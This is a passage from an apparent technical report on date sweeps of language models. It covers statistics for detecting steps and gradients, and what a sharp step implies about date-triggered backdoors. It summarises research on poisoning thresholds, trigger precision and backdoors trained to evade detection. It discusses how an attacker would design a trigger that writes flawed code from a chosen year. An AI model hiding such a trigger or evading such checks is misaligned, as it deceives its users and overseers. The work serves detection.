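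A hidden date could create a step by itself. Suppose a provider inserts a date in December 2026 and the tester states dates from 2020 to 2029. The model might accept stated dates up to the hidden one and treat later ones as hypothetical. Its behaviour would then change between May 2026 and May 2027, where the suspicious jump appeared in the coding sweep. If the tester repeated the sweep a year later, the step would move by a year.

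A tester can check for a hidden date by asking the model for the date, first with an empty prompt and then with a stated date that conflicts with the real one. In the forum test described in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, GPT-5 mini generated an explanation that it had followed a conflicting date in a system message. A model that gives the stated date may still have received a hidden one, which could influence its behaviour.

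With an open model, the tester can inspect the complete input and fix the date in the template. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used testing packages and leaderboards, and none fixed the date by default. In the records they inspected from one leaderboard, the prompts were dated 26 July 2024, although the test had run on 27 September.

### How many answers are enough?

The number of answers needed at each date depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect. For two rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation is

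n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here z₁ depends on the tolerated rate of false alarms, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5 percent. z₂ depends on the power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists, and is 0.84 for 80 percent power. With these values, the tester needs about 140 answers per date to tell a flaw rate of 5 percent from one of 15 percent.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Five answers to each of 40 prompts therefore usually carry less information than one answer to each of 200, so adding new prompts is usually better than sampling old ones more often.

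More comparisons produce more false alarms. If the date had no effect, a tester who made 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level would have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the threshold falls to 0.25 percent, z₁ rises to 3.02, and the tester needs about 260 answers per date instead of 140.

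Zahran and colleagues tried about 52 years without correcting for the number of comparisons, and noted that two or three could appear significant by chance. The losses in Llama-3.2-3B's knowledge score at 1941 and 1950, described earlier, were the only two on that test to appear significant. The smaller one, at 1950, could easily be a false alarm, while the one at 1941 is harder to dismiss. In their main search for damaging dates, they divided the 5 percent significance threshold by 24, the number of combinations of model and test. With this correction, one loss of 15.6 points, which had an uncorrected p-value of 0.011, no longer counted as significant.

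Large steps take far fewer answers to detect than small gradients. The formula gives about 14 answers per date for a jump from 14 to 60 percent, but about 1,300 for a drift from 14 to 18 percent. A sweep with few answers per date will therefore tend to find the big jump and miss any slow rise before or after it, making the curve look more like a clean step than it is.

### The "winter break" test

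In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. It gave shorter answers and sometimes told them to do the work themselves. One theory was that the model had learned from its training data that people slow down in December.

The developer Rob Lynch tested this with the May and December comparison mentioned earlier. Willison reports that the average length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December. A t-test, which compares two averages, gave a p-value below 0.00000023. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* treated the winter-break theory as possible but unproven.

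Others soon failed to reproduce the difference. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that the Harvard researcher Ian Arawjo considered the t-test invalid because the lengths of ChatGPT's answers do not follow a normal distribution. Arawjo used a test suited to such data and found no significant difference. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, he thought any difference was too small for users to notice. BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a replication that used 80 answers per month and found a p-value of about 0.089.

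The objection that answer lengths may not be normally distributed is a weaker argument against the t-test than it sounds, because with Lynch's 477 answers per month the averages are nearly normally distributed unless a few extreme answers dominate. The replication, with 80 answers per month, was too small to refute the original. Lynch's averages and p-value imply a standard deviation of about 630, so if the true difference was the 212 he measured, a test of that size would reach significance only a little more than half the time.

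The result still does not support the winter-break theory. Lynch used one coding prompt, so his test cannot show that the model wrote less in December on other tasks. The results for May and December might also differ only because the wording differs. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a knowledge test varied about as much across six wordings of the system prompt as across all the dates of 2024. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that training text from December might be less detailed, but that the difference was small enough to be chance.

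The more basic problem is that two dates cannot show the shape of the response. The same two averages would fit a gradual decline from May, a sudden drop in any month from June onwards, a dip in December alone, or irregular variation from month to month. Only some of these patterns involve winter. To test the theory, Lynch would have needed to run many prompts with dates from all twelve months of several years. The theory would have held up only if the answers became shorter every winter.

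### A ten-year example

Suppose a tester sends the same 200 coding prompts for 3 May of each year from 2020 to 2029 and gets these results:

| Stated year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions out of 200 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 58 | 61 | 57 | 60 | 62 |
| Share (%) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 28.5 | 30.0 | 31.0 |

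The invented data appear to contain a step between 2024 and 2025. To compare this with other descriptions, the tester can calculate the log-likelihood of each, which measures how probable the description makes the data:

ℓ = Σ [xᵢ ln pᵢ + (200 − xᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

Here xᵢ is the number of flawed functions in year i and pᵢ is the rate that the description assigns to that year. Values closer to zero are better. For simplicity, the calculations below treat all 2,000 answers as independent.

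If the rate is the same in every year, the best estimate is 343 out of 2,000, or 17.15 percent, and ℓ is −916.5. If the rate steps up in 2025, the best estimates are 4.5 percent before the step and 29.8 percent after it, and ℓ is −792.7, so the step describes the data far better. Moving the step a year earlier lowers ℓ to −825.2, and moving it a year later lowers ℓ to −840.0.

#### Trend tests

A trend test checks whether a rate tends to rise or fall with the date. For counts like these, the usual choice is the Cochran–Armitage test:

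z = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)xᵢ / √[p̄(1 − p̄) × 200 × Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²],

where tᵢ is the year, t̄ is the average year and p̄ is the overall rate. Without a trend, z usually lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Over all ten years it is 13.3, which is overwhelming evidence of a rise. But a step produces a trend as surely as a gradient does, so this result says little about the shape.

It is more useful to run the test separately on each side of the step. The test detects no gradient within either half, with z at 0.54 for 2020 to 2024 and 0.34 for 2025 to 2029. A gradient may still exist, because the 95 percent confidence intervals allow a rise of up to about 1.2 percentage points a year before the step and 2.4 points a year after it. Any such gradient would be small compared with the jump of about 25 points.

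Kendall's τ tests for a trend using only the order of the values. It is the number of pairs of dates in which the rate rises minus the number in which it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. The ten years form 45 pairs, and the rate rises in 39 and falls in 6, so τ is 33/45, or 0.73.

Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, applied this test to a dose-response question in language models. He trained 45 small models on speech addressed to children, at three sizes and three training lengths. He measured how much the probability of a noun rose when the preceding text had used it to name an object zero, one, two or three times. The trend was positive and significant in all nine combinations of size and training length. Yet in the largest models with the longest training, only 12 of 25 individual curves rose at every repetition, so a clear overall trend does not mean that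 each prompt's curve is monotonic.

#### Changepoint tests

The tester chose the position of the step after looking at the data, and this makes the step look more convincing than it should. Even random data will have some position where the two sides happen to differ. A changepoint test allows for the search by trying every possible position and taking the largest value of

2(ℓ_step − ℓ_constant).

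In the example, there are nine possible positions, and the largest value is about 248, at the boundary between 2024 and 2025. To find out how large the maximum gets by chance, the tester shuffles each prompt's ten results among the dates, repeats the whole search and records the new maximum. Shuffling within each prompt preserves the differences in difficulty between prompts. If none of 10,000 shuffled data sets reaches 248, the p-value is 1 in 10,001. Algorithms that look for several changepoints, like the one used on models' knowledge of news events, extend the same approach.

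Shuffling removes gradual trends as well as steps, so a steady rise could also produce a tiny p-value. The tester therefore also has to compare the step with a gradual alternative. The best-fitting logistic curve that rises from 0 towards 100 percent has a log-likelihood of −822.5, about 30 lower than the step's. The step has three adjustable parameters (two rates and a position) and the curve has two, but one extra parameter is far too little to explain the gap.

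A steeper curve between two fixed levels is much harder to exclude. Suppose the rate rises from 4.5 to 29.8 percent along a logistic curve centred midway between the 2024 and 2025 dates, with k = 4. The middle 80 percent of this rise takes about 13 months. The expected rates are 7.5 percent in 2024 and 26.8 percent in 2025. ℓ is −793.3, almost the same as for the step, so these data cannot distinguish an overnight change from one that takes about a year.

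The tester can distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one by adding dates between 3 May 2024 and 3 May 2025. On the gradual curve, the rate would be about 11 percent in early August, 17 percent in early November and 23 percent in early February. If the change is sudden, the rate at every date would be near 4.5 or 29.8 percent, and the tester can keep halving the interval to find the exact day. New prompts are best for these tests because they also show whether the step occurs only with the original 200.

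#### Isotonic regression

The flaw rate falls slightly from 2021 to 2022 and again from 2026 to 2027. Isotonic regression can show whether these dips are evidence against a monotonic curve. It finds the curve that fits best among all those that never fall, without assuming a step, a straight line or any other shape. With 200 answers every year, the fitted rate for year i is

p̂ᵢ = max over a ≤ i of [min over b ≥ i of the average rate from year a to year b].

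In practice, the calculation goes through the years in order. Whenever a rate is lower than the one before it, the two years are merged and both receive their average, and the merging continues until no fall remains. In the example, 2021 and 2022 both become 4.25 percent, and 2026 and 2027 both become 29.5 percent. The fitted rates are:

4.0, 4.25, 4.25, 4.5, 5.5, 29.0, 29.5, 29.5, 30.0 and 31.0 percent.

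Giving every year its own rate improves the log-likelihood by only 0.37 over this curve. To judge whether that gain is meaningful, the tester can simulate many data sets from the fitted curve and see how often random variation produces a larger gain. EFSA's reviewers asked the same question about the curves for hormone-disrupting chemicals.

The fitted curve rises 27 points in total, and 23.5 of those points, or 87 percent, come between 2024 and 2025. If the rise were steady over the same ten years, each of the nine intervals would contribute about 11 percent.

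## Does a sharp step at one year point to a backdoor?

In the ten-year example, 87 percent of the rise in flawed code came between two neighbouring dates. Suppose the tester has checked the scoring, tried more dates in the gap and found that the rate jumps from one day to the next. The argument for suspecting a backdoor then depends on the two premises from the first section, that planted triggers produce sharp changes and that ordinary reasoning about dates produces gradual ones.

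The strongest argument that a sharp step points to a backdoor is based on the attacker's incentives. Testers may notice a backdoor that activates too early, and one that seldom works after its date is of little use. So an attacker has good reason to train the model to behave normally on every earlier date and misbehave reliably on later ones, which would produce a step.

The second premise has the exceptions described earlier: ordinary models also show steps when a rule takes effect, when their training data ends, or when they stop treating the date as real. The first premise is about planted triggers. Researchers have measured these directly, but mostly with words or phrases as the triggers.

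### How often a planted trigger works

Khilar's backdoors clearly support the premise, because they worked almost every time without lowering clean accuracy, even though the trigger phrase appeared in only one in eight training examples. They also survived attempts to disguise them. In one series, Khilar retrained some of the model's layers on clean data, as an attacker might to hide the tampering. The average attack success rate stayed between 98 and 100 percent across five versions of this retraining. But the models had at most about half a billion parameters, and the task was artificial.

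In larger models too, a planted trigger can work at an intermediate rate, depending on how many poisoned examples the model has seen and what training came afterwards. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the trigger, but 100 were not. In a second experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. The attack success rate reached almost 100 percent, then slowly fell when training continued on clean text.

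Some planted triggers hardly work. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines Gaperon, a family of English and French models with harmless backdoors that switch the language of the answer. These backdoors can reach an attack success rate of 99 percent, but in early tests the released models did not respond reliably to the triggers, possibly because their training included very few examples of them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports even weaker triggers. When 0.01 or 0.0005 percent of the training text was poisoned, the backdoor behavior appeared on at most 1.4 percent of prompts with the trigger and on none without it.

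The height of a step is therefore informative too. Let f be the share of prompts on which the trigger works. Suppose that the code is always flawed when it works, and is flawed at the ordinary rate b when it does not. The rate under the trigger is then

a = f + (1 − f)b.

In the original coding sweep, b is 14 percent and a is 60 percent, so f is about 53 percent. A trigger as reliable as Khilar's would have brought the rate close to 100 percent.

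A second trigger condition could explain the lower figure. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a model that shows a political slant only when the user both claims to work for the US federal government and asks for a position on policy. A date trigger could likewise work only on certain kinds of coding task. If about half of the tester's prompts were of those kinds, only the responses to that half would change in 2027, and they would change completely. Plotting the results for each prompt separately would reveal this.

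At the other extreme, a trigger that worked on 1.4 percent of prompts would raise the rate of flawed code only from 14 to 15.2 percent. By the sample-size formula given earlier, the tester would need about 13,500 answers per date for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, so a weak backdoor can easily produce a curve that looks flat.

### Prompts that nearly match the trigger

If a trigger starts in 2027, the step will be sharp only if the model behaves normally on near misses, such as a prompt dated 2026. Souly and colleagues measured this kind of precision as near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, both near-trigger accuracy and clean accuracy stayed high.

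Haselhorst and colleagues obtained an even cleaner separation with a trigger defined by meaning. Their model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. It did so on every triggering prompt and on none of the others, including near misses such as prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without the obsession. But the models in both studies were trained on near misses as well as triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues' training data included about as many near misses with normal replies as triggers with quotations, and Khilar trained models to answer honestly after decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger.

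The Voldemort backdoor was also less sharp early in training, when it misfired on a significant fraction of non-triggering prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues then added a penalty to help the backdoor evade their detection method, which looks for unusual activity inside the model. With the mildest penalty, one version worked on only 43 percent of triggering prompts and misfired on 6 percent of the others. A date trigger hidden this way might produce a lower and less distinct step.

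Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes backdoors as "fuzzy" because partial or corrupted copies of a trigger often still work. In some models, a single token of the trigger is enough. In one of the paper's examples, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and its first few letters alone might activate the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a public model with the same trigger and found that related prompts, such as "you are now deployed", did not activate the backdoor. The two findings are compatible because these prompts resemble the trigger mainly in meaning, whereas a fragment shares its spelling.

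The years 2026 and 2027 are consecutive and share three of their four digits, so a backdoor triggered by 2027 might also partly activate for 2026 unless the attacker trained the model to behave normally for that year.

Other experiments disagree about how much a trigger can change before it stops working. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, found much more sensitivity in a model with 80 million parameters. They trained it to classify film reviews as positive when the review ended with "tell me seriously", and then tested it on negative reviews:

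| Text added to a negative review | Classified as positive (%) |
|---|---|
| Full phrase at the end | 99 |
| Full phrase at the start | 68 |
| Full phrase at a random place | 35 |
| Only "seriously", at the end | 21 |

A model fine-tuned on clean data made this mistake on about 10 percent of reviews with the full phrase, so "seriously" alone kept only about an eighth of the backdoor's effect. With longer triggers, keeping more of the original words could raise the success rate. So the response to a planted trigger can be a matter of degree.

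How sharp the step is for a date trigger probably depends on the attacker's training data. An attacker who includes many examples of sound code dated 2026 should get a clean step at 2027. One who contrasts 2027 only with 2015 might get a backdoor that partly works in 2025 and 2026, which would look like a short gradient. The first premise is therefore more convincing if the attacker is careful.

### A trigger on one year, or on every year from then on

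Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, and Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, trained and scored date-switched test models on only two neighbouring years. The training rewarded a sharp difference between those years. That difference tells us little about the response to any other year, which depends on how the model generalises.

Suppose that an attacker trains a model on sound code dated 2026 and flawed code dated 2027. At least four rules would fit these examples perfectly:

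| Rule the model might learn | 2017 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed only in 2027 | sound | sound | sound | flawed | sound | sound |
| Flawed from 2027 on | sound | sound | sound | flawed | flawed | flawed |
| Flawed except in 2026 | flawed | flawed | sound | flawed | flawed | flawed |
| Flawed if the year ends in 7 | flawed | sound | sound | flawed | sound | flawed |

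Only the second rule produces a step. The first produces a single-year spike, and the third a single-year dip. The attacker can train on more years to make the model more likely to learn the intended rule, but may not know which rule it learned without running a date sweep.

Using the trigger function T from the first section, a one-year trigger and a from-then-on trigger are:

T(d) = 1 if d falls in 2027, and 0 otherwise;

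T(d) = 1 if d is 1 January 2027 or later, and 0 otherwise.

A sweep that stops in 2027 can't distinguish a trigger that works only in 2027 from one that works from 2027 onwards. The tester needs later dates, and 2028 alone may not be enough, because an imprecise one-year trigger could partly work in 2028 too. If the rate is low in 2026 and high throughout 2027, a low rate in 2029 and 2030 favours a one-year trigger, while a high rate at every later date favours a from-then-on trigger. Extra dates around New Year also help, because the rate should change at both the start and end of 2027 for a one-year trigger, but only at the start for a from-then-on trigger. Dates several decades ahead are less useful, because the model may treat them as fictional.

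A model can implement a one-year trigger by recognising the characters "2027". A from-then-on trigger must also work in years that the attacker did not include in training, so the model has to use the order of the years. The from-then-on trigger is more useful to most attackers because it keeps working after twelve months.

Steps and spikes also tend to have different innocent explanations. A new law or the model's training cutoff would usually produce a step, because the law normally stays in force and the training data does not resume. An event in the training data, such as the pandemic, is more likely to affect only a year or two. A spike at a year after the cutoff has fewer ordinary explanations, but isolated effects do occur without any known backdoor. For example, Llama-3.2-3B loses accuracy at 1941.

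### Backdoors with a gradient

Haselhorst and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes their model produce sexist content when the user writes something openly racist. The more strongly racist the prompt, the more likely the backdoor is to activate, and a mild or passing remark usually has no effect. A plot of the activation rate against the strength of the racism would therefore show a gradient, even though the backdoor is deliberate.

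A date trigger could work similarly if it depended on how strongly the prompt suggested that 2027 had arrived. In an implied-date sweep, one file timestamp from January 2027 might activate it occasionally, and a folder of emails and news from later that year might activate it nearly every time. Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, built a backdoor whose effects grow through four stages as the model encounters more triggers, regardless of the date.

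Sharp triggers can also add up to a gradual curve if they switch on in different years for different coding tasks, so a gradual curve does not rule out a backdoor. A steady rise in harmful behaviour needs an explanation whether or not anyone planted it.

### What a missing gradient adds

A tester who has found a step should not count the missing gradient as a second piece of evidence, because a step is by definition flat on both sides.

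Suppose the tester first learns only that a behaviour is more common in 2029 than in 2020, and then learns that the whole change came between two neighbouring dates. How much the second finding adds to the evidence for a backdoor depends on how an ordinary model would do the task. Hill's criterion doesn't help here, because it concerns whether an exposure has any effect.

A sharp step doesn't help distinguish a backdoor from correct behaviour if the task contains a rule about dates. A model that correctly applies a voting age should change its answer on the date a person reaches that age, and a model with a backdoor triggered on that date should change just as abruptly.

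A sharp step is more surprising when the task requires a judgement about time. For example, a model might warn users that its information about a software library could be out of date. That becomes a little more likely each month, so the warnings should become more common gradually. A sudden rise would be mildly suspicious, although a model without a backdoor might also show one if it had learned that support for the library would end on a particular day.

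The date should not matter in the coding sweep, because the safe way to look up a name in a database is the same in 2026 as in 2027. An ordinary model's curve should therefore be flat, and any large change needs explaining. A gradual change could have a diffuse cause, such as the model imitating the coding habits of different periods. An abrupt change makes that explanation less likely, and the task has no date-dependent rule that would explain it instead.

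To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that on the voting task, among models whose answers change, the change is abrupt in 95 percent of both backdoored and clean models. Seeing an abrupt change then does not alter the odds of a backdoor. If the figures for the database task are 90 percent of backdoored models and 30 percent of clean ones, seeing an abrupt change there triples the odds.

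All of this assumes that the sweep had enough answers per date to detect a gradient.

### How likely is a backdoor?

Bayes' theorem combines the evidence from a step with the probability of a backdoor beforehand, called the prior. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 percent of models of some kind have a date-triggered backdoor, and that a step appears in 90 percent of the backdoored models and 20 percent of the clean ones. Then

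P(backdoor | step) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 0.043.

Finding a step raises the probability of a backdoor from 1 percent to about 4 percent. Of 100,000 models, 1,000 have backdoors and 99,000 do not. The tester finds steps in 900 of the backdoored models and 19,800 of the clean ones, so most models with steps have no backdoor.

Now suppose that the tester finds something more specific: a step in a harmful behaviour, at a date with no external meaning. No rule takes effect then, the date is not near the model's training cutoff or a date inserted by the provider, and no known event falls on it. Suppose that only 0.5 percent of clean models show such a step, but that 90 percent of backdoored models still do. The probability becomes

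(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.645,

or about 65 percent. In the group of 100,000 models, the 900 backdoored ones now stand beside only 495 clean ones.

The step alone multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 4.5 (90 divided by 20), while the specific finding multiplies them by 180 (90 divided by 0.5). The location and content of the change therefore contribute a further factor of 40, much more than its shape does. For a model with a training cutoff of June 2026, the jump between May 2026 and May 2027 in the original coding sweep would not count as specific, because the cutoff falls between the two dates. The tester would first have to find the exact day of the change.

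By the same calculation, a gradient provides little additional reassurance. If 5 percent of backdoored models and 30 percent of clean ones produce a gradient, finding one lowers the probability of a backdoor about sixfold, from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. The final probability is low mainly because it started at 1 percent.

The prior matters just as much when the tester finds a step:

| Probability of a backdoor beforehand (%) | After finding any step (%) | After finding a harmful step at a date with no external meaning (%) |
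|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 15 |
| 1 | 4 | 65 |
| 10 | 33 | 95 |

A tester might start with a low prior probability of a backdoor for a model obtained directly from a developer with good security, and a higher one for an anonymous copy that someone has modified. Other tests can raise the prior. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models, but that none reliably reveals the backdoor itself. A date sweep could be a useful next test for a flagged model because it searches for one kind of trigger.

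The 90 percent figure in the second calculation is probably too high. Some attackers would choose a date with an innocent explanation, such as the day a new security standard takes effect. If only 45 percent of backdoored models had a harmful step at a date with no external meaning, the probability that a model with such a step has a backdoor would be about 48 percent.

The figure of 0.5 percent matters even more and is hard to establish, because a tester would have to run the same sweep on many models known to be clean. Even if none of 600 clean models showed a harmful step of this kind, the tester could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate was below about 0.5 percent. Versions of the same model would provide less evidence than independent models, because they might share quirks.

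A suspicious step is also weaker evidence if the tester has searched many behaviours to find it. Suppose the tester examines 50 harmful behaviours, and a clean model has an independent 0.5 percent chance of a suspicious step in each. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 percent. If the tester reports whichever behaviour looks worst, the probability of a backdoor falls back to about 4 percent, the same as for a step of any kind. To keep the stronger evidence, the tester has to choose the behaviour before the sweep, or repeat the result with new prompts and allow for the number of behaviours examined.

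## What do jumps up and down across the years mean?

Many date sweeps produce a curve that rises and falls from one year to the next, rather than a step or a gradient. In an experiment with an airline booking agent, a dip at a single date stood out.

### An airline agent on fifteen dates

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests language models as customer-service agents. The model has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database of flights and reservations, and it talks to a customer played by another language model. It succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the customer has received all the information the task requires. The policy document gives the time as 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, and some rules depend on it, such as one that lets customers cancel a basic economy ticket only within 24 hours of booking.

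An experiment in a public code repository tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The model attempted each task five times on each of 15 stated dates from 1924 to 2124, for a total of 3,750 conversations. The author moved the dates in the scenario along with the stated date, so the correct actions should have stayed the same.

The agent scored lowest at the original 2024 date, where it succeeded in 58 percent of single trials and passed 34 percent of the tasks in all five trials. It scored highest at the 2029 date, where it passed 56 percent of the tasks in all five. The agent failed one task all five times at the original date and passed it at every other date.

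Requiring five successes in a row magnifies small differences in the underlying success rate, which makes the gap between 34 and 56 percent look dramatic. The score also depends on only 50 tasks. If the true score were 45 percent at every date and each date were tested on a fresh set of 50 tasks, the highest and lowest of 15 measured scores would differ by about 24 points on average. Using the same tasks at every date reduces this noise, especially if the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails many of them.

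### Is the difference larger than chance?

The smallest p-value from comparing each of the other 14 dates with the original is 0.007. Correcting for the 14 comparisons raises it to about 0.1, which is weak evidence of a difference.

All 14 comparisons also use the original date as their baseline, so if the agent's conversations at that date went badly by chance, every other date would look better. When the noise is equal at every date, any two of these differences have a correlation of 0.5, so 14 apparent improvements are much weaker evidence than 14 independent ones would be.

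A simpler check uses only the ranking. If dates did not matter, the original date would have a 1 in 15 chance (about 7 percent) of ranking last. If ranking first would have seemed just as remarkable, the relevant chance is 2 in 15 (about 13 percent).

Pooling the other dates gives a more sensitive test. Their average success rate is 65.7 percent, 7.7 points above the original date. The p-value would be about 0.016 if all the trials were independent, but they are not, because some tasks are much easier than others. If the trials were independent and every task had a 58 percent success rate, the agent would have passed all five trials on only about 7 percent of tasks (0.58⁵), but it did so on 34 percent.

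The pooled test probably overstates the noise if the claim is only about these 50 tasks, because every task appears at every date, so differences in difficulty cancel out when dates are compared. To support a claim about airline tasks in general, the gap would have to appear consistently across tasks, and 50 is a small sample.

The task that failed only at the original date accounts for 2 of the 7.7 points. If it passed all 70 of its trials at other dates, removing it leaves success rates of 59.2 and 65.0 percent, and the p-value rises to about 0.07. This shows how much one task contributes, but it is not a fair test of the date, because removing the most extreme task is bound to shrink the gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one agent configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300.

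Chance is a poor explanation for that airline task, however. If a task has five failures in 75 trials, the probability that all five fall on the same date is 15 in 17,259,390. Even after allowing for 50 tasks, the probability is about 1 in 23,000. Something about the original scenario probably affected this task.

The task depends on a workaround. The airline does not allow changes to a basic economy flight, but a customer can upgrade to a higher cabin and then change the flight. Anthropic describes a later model using the same workaround, in a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*. In those cases, the agent was supposed to refuse, so using the workaround lowered its score. More explicit wording in the policy stopped the behaviour. Whether to offer the workaround is therefore a borderline decision, and a small change in the prompt might change it.

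The testing setup may also matter more than the date. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces Anthropic's launch figures, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 70.0 percent on the τ²-bench airline tasks. That is 12 points above the 58 percent in the date experiment, presumably for the same original date.

### Faults in the shifted scenarios

The shifted scenarios had two faults. Some example dates kept their original values when the other dates moved, so a prompt set in 1924 could still contain an example from 2024. Some flights were also missing on the shifted dates. A missing flight can make a task impossible, but it can also make one easier by removing a tempting wrong choice.

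These faults matter because the scenario was shifted for the other 14 dates but not for the original one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the date from the effect of the shifting. Shifting everything by one week, within May 2024, would have been a useful control. If the score had risen as much as it did for 2029, the shifting process would probably have been the cause.

Some of the original tasks were also faulty. Princeton's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version of the τ-bench airline test that keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. Some of the removed tasks had wrong answer keys, and some referred to past dates that made the requested action impossible. If τ²-bench kept any of the tasks with past dates, an incomplete shift could have made them possible by moving the stated date but not the date in the request.

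### What each explanation predicts

An irregular curve has several possible causes, which predict different patterns:

| Possible cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The jumps change places when the tester repeats the sweep, and shrink with more answers |
| Familiar benchmark date | The published date stands out, but only on that benchmark |
| Distance from the present | The curve forms a V or inverted V centred near the training cutoff |
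| Strong associations | A well-known year stands out, mainly on related tasks |
| Splitting of digits | Changes fall at decade boundaries or repeat with the last digit, and differ between models that split numbers differently |
| Weekdays and leap years | Years with the same calendar give similar results |
| One-year trigger | One behaviour changes throughout a single year and returns to normal outside it |

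### Sampling noise and fragile answers

Agents' scores are noisy because each conversation involves many choices. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a set of software tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

In the airline experiment, the standard error of the single-trial success rate is about 3 points at each date if the trials are independent. Even if the date had no effect, the best and worst of 15 dates would then differ by about 10 points on average. A tester should therefore expect an up-and-down curve from noise alone. Toxicologists have the same difficulty when a single outlying dose group seems to change a curve's direction.

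An accidental jump can survive repeated sweeps. If a model always picks the most likely next piece of text, the jump recurs exactly, even if it comes from one small change early in an answer. In tests by Zahran and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 49.0 percent on following instructions for one date and 72.9 percent for another, both between 2024 and 2026. On the date that lowered the score most, 2 February 2024, it failed to reach a final answer on 42 of 96 prompts, compared with 28 for the baseline date. Rerunning the same prompts would reproduce the low score but would not show that the date affects instruction-following in general.

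Testing with new prompts is a better check. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each model's results on pairs of multiple-choice tests across the dates of 2024. On a given date, the two scores were on the same side of their yearly averages only 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. So most of these jumps are specific to one combination of model, date and questions.

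### Familiar benchmark dates

The τ-bench paper appeared in June 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, so its training data could include the benchmark. The model might then associate 15 May 2024 with the airline tasks or their answers.

The experiment found the lowest score at the original date, whereas the simplest version of this explanation predicts a higher score there because remembered answers should help. Familiarity could lower a score if the model remembered a wrong answer key or behaved differently because it recognised a test, but there is no direct evidence of either here.

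Benchmark answers have also reached airline agents through their prompts. Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* page in December 2025 because the file of worked examples in the agent's prompt contained test tasks. This kind of leak would help the agent with those tasks, but it doesn't show that a model has learned to recognise a date.

If familiarity were the cause, the effect should disappear when the tester keeps the date but writes new airline tasks. It should also appear on the published dates of other benchmarks.

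### Distance from the present

A V fits the experiment badly. It could explain the low score in 2024, which is close to the model's cutoff, but the highest score came only five years later, in 2029. In a V, 1924 and 2124 should have higher scores than 2029 because they are much further from the cutoff, even if the model compresses distant years logarithmically.

Distance also does not explain the losses Zahran and colleagues found. They tried 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, two dates that a misconfigured computer clock can produce. Both are well before the cutoffs of all six models, yet accuracy changed by −6.2 to +5.2 points, much as it did for random dates. In Llama-3.2-3B, years in the remote past and far future usually harmed instruction-following less than years from 1800 to 1990 did.

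### Years with strong associations

Some years are closely associated with events, such as 1945 with the end of the Second World War or 2001 with the attacks of 11 September. These associations affected the economic forecasts described earlier, but in that case the events were relevant to the task.

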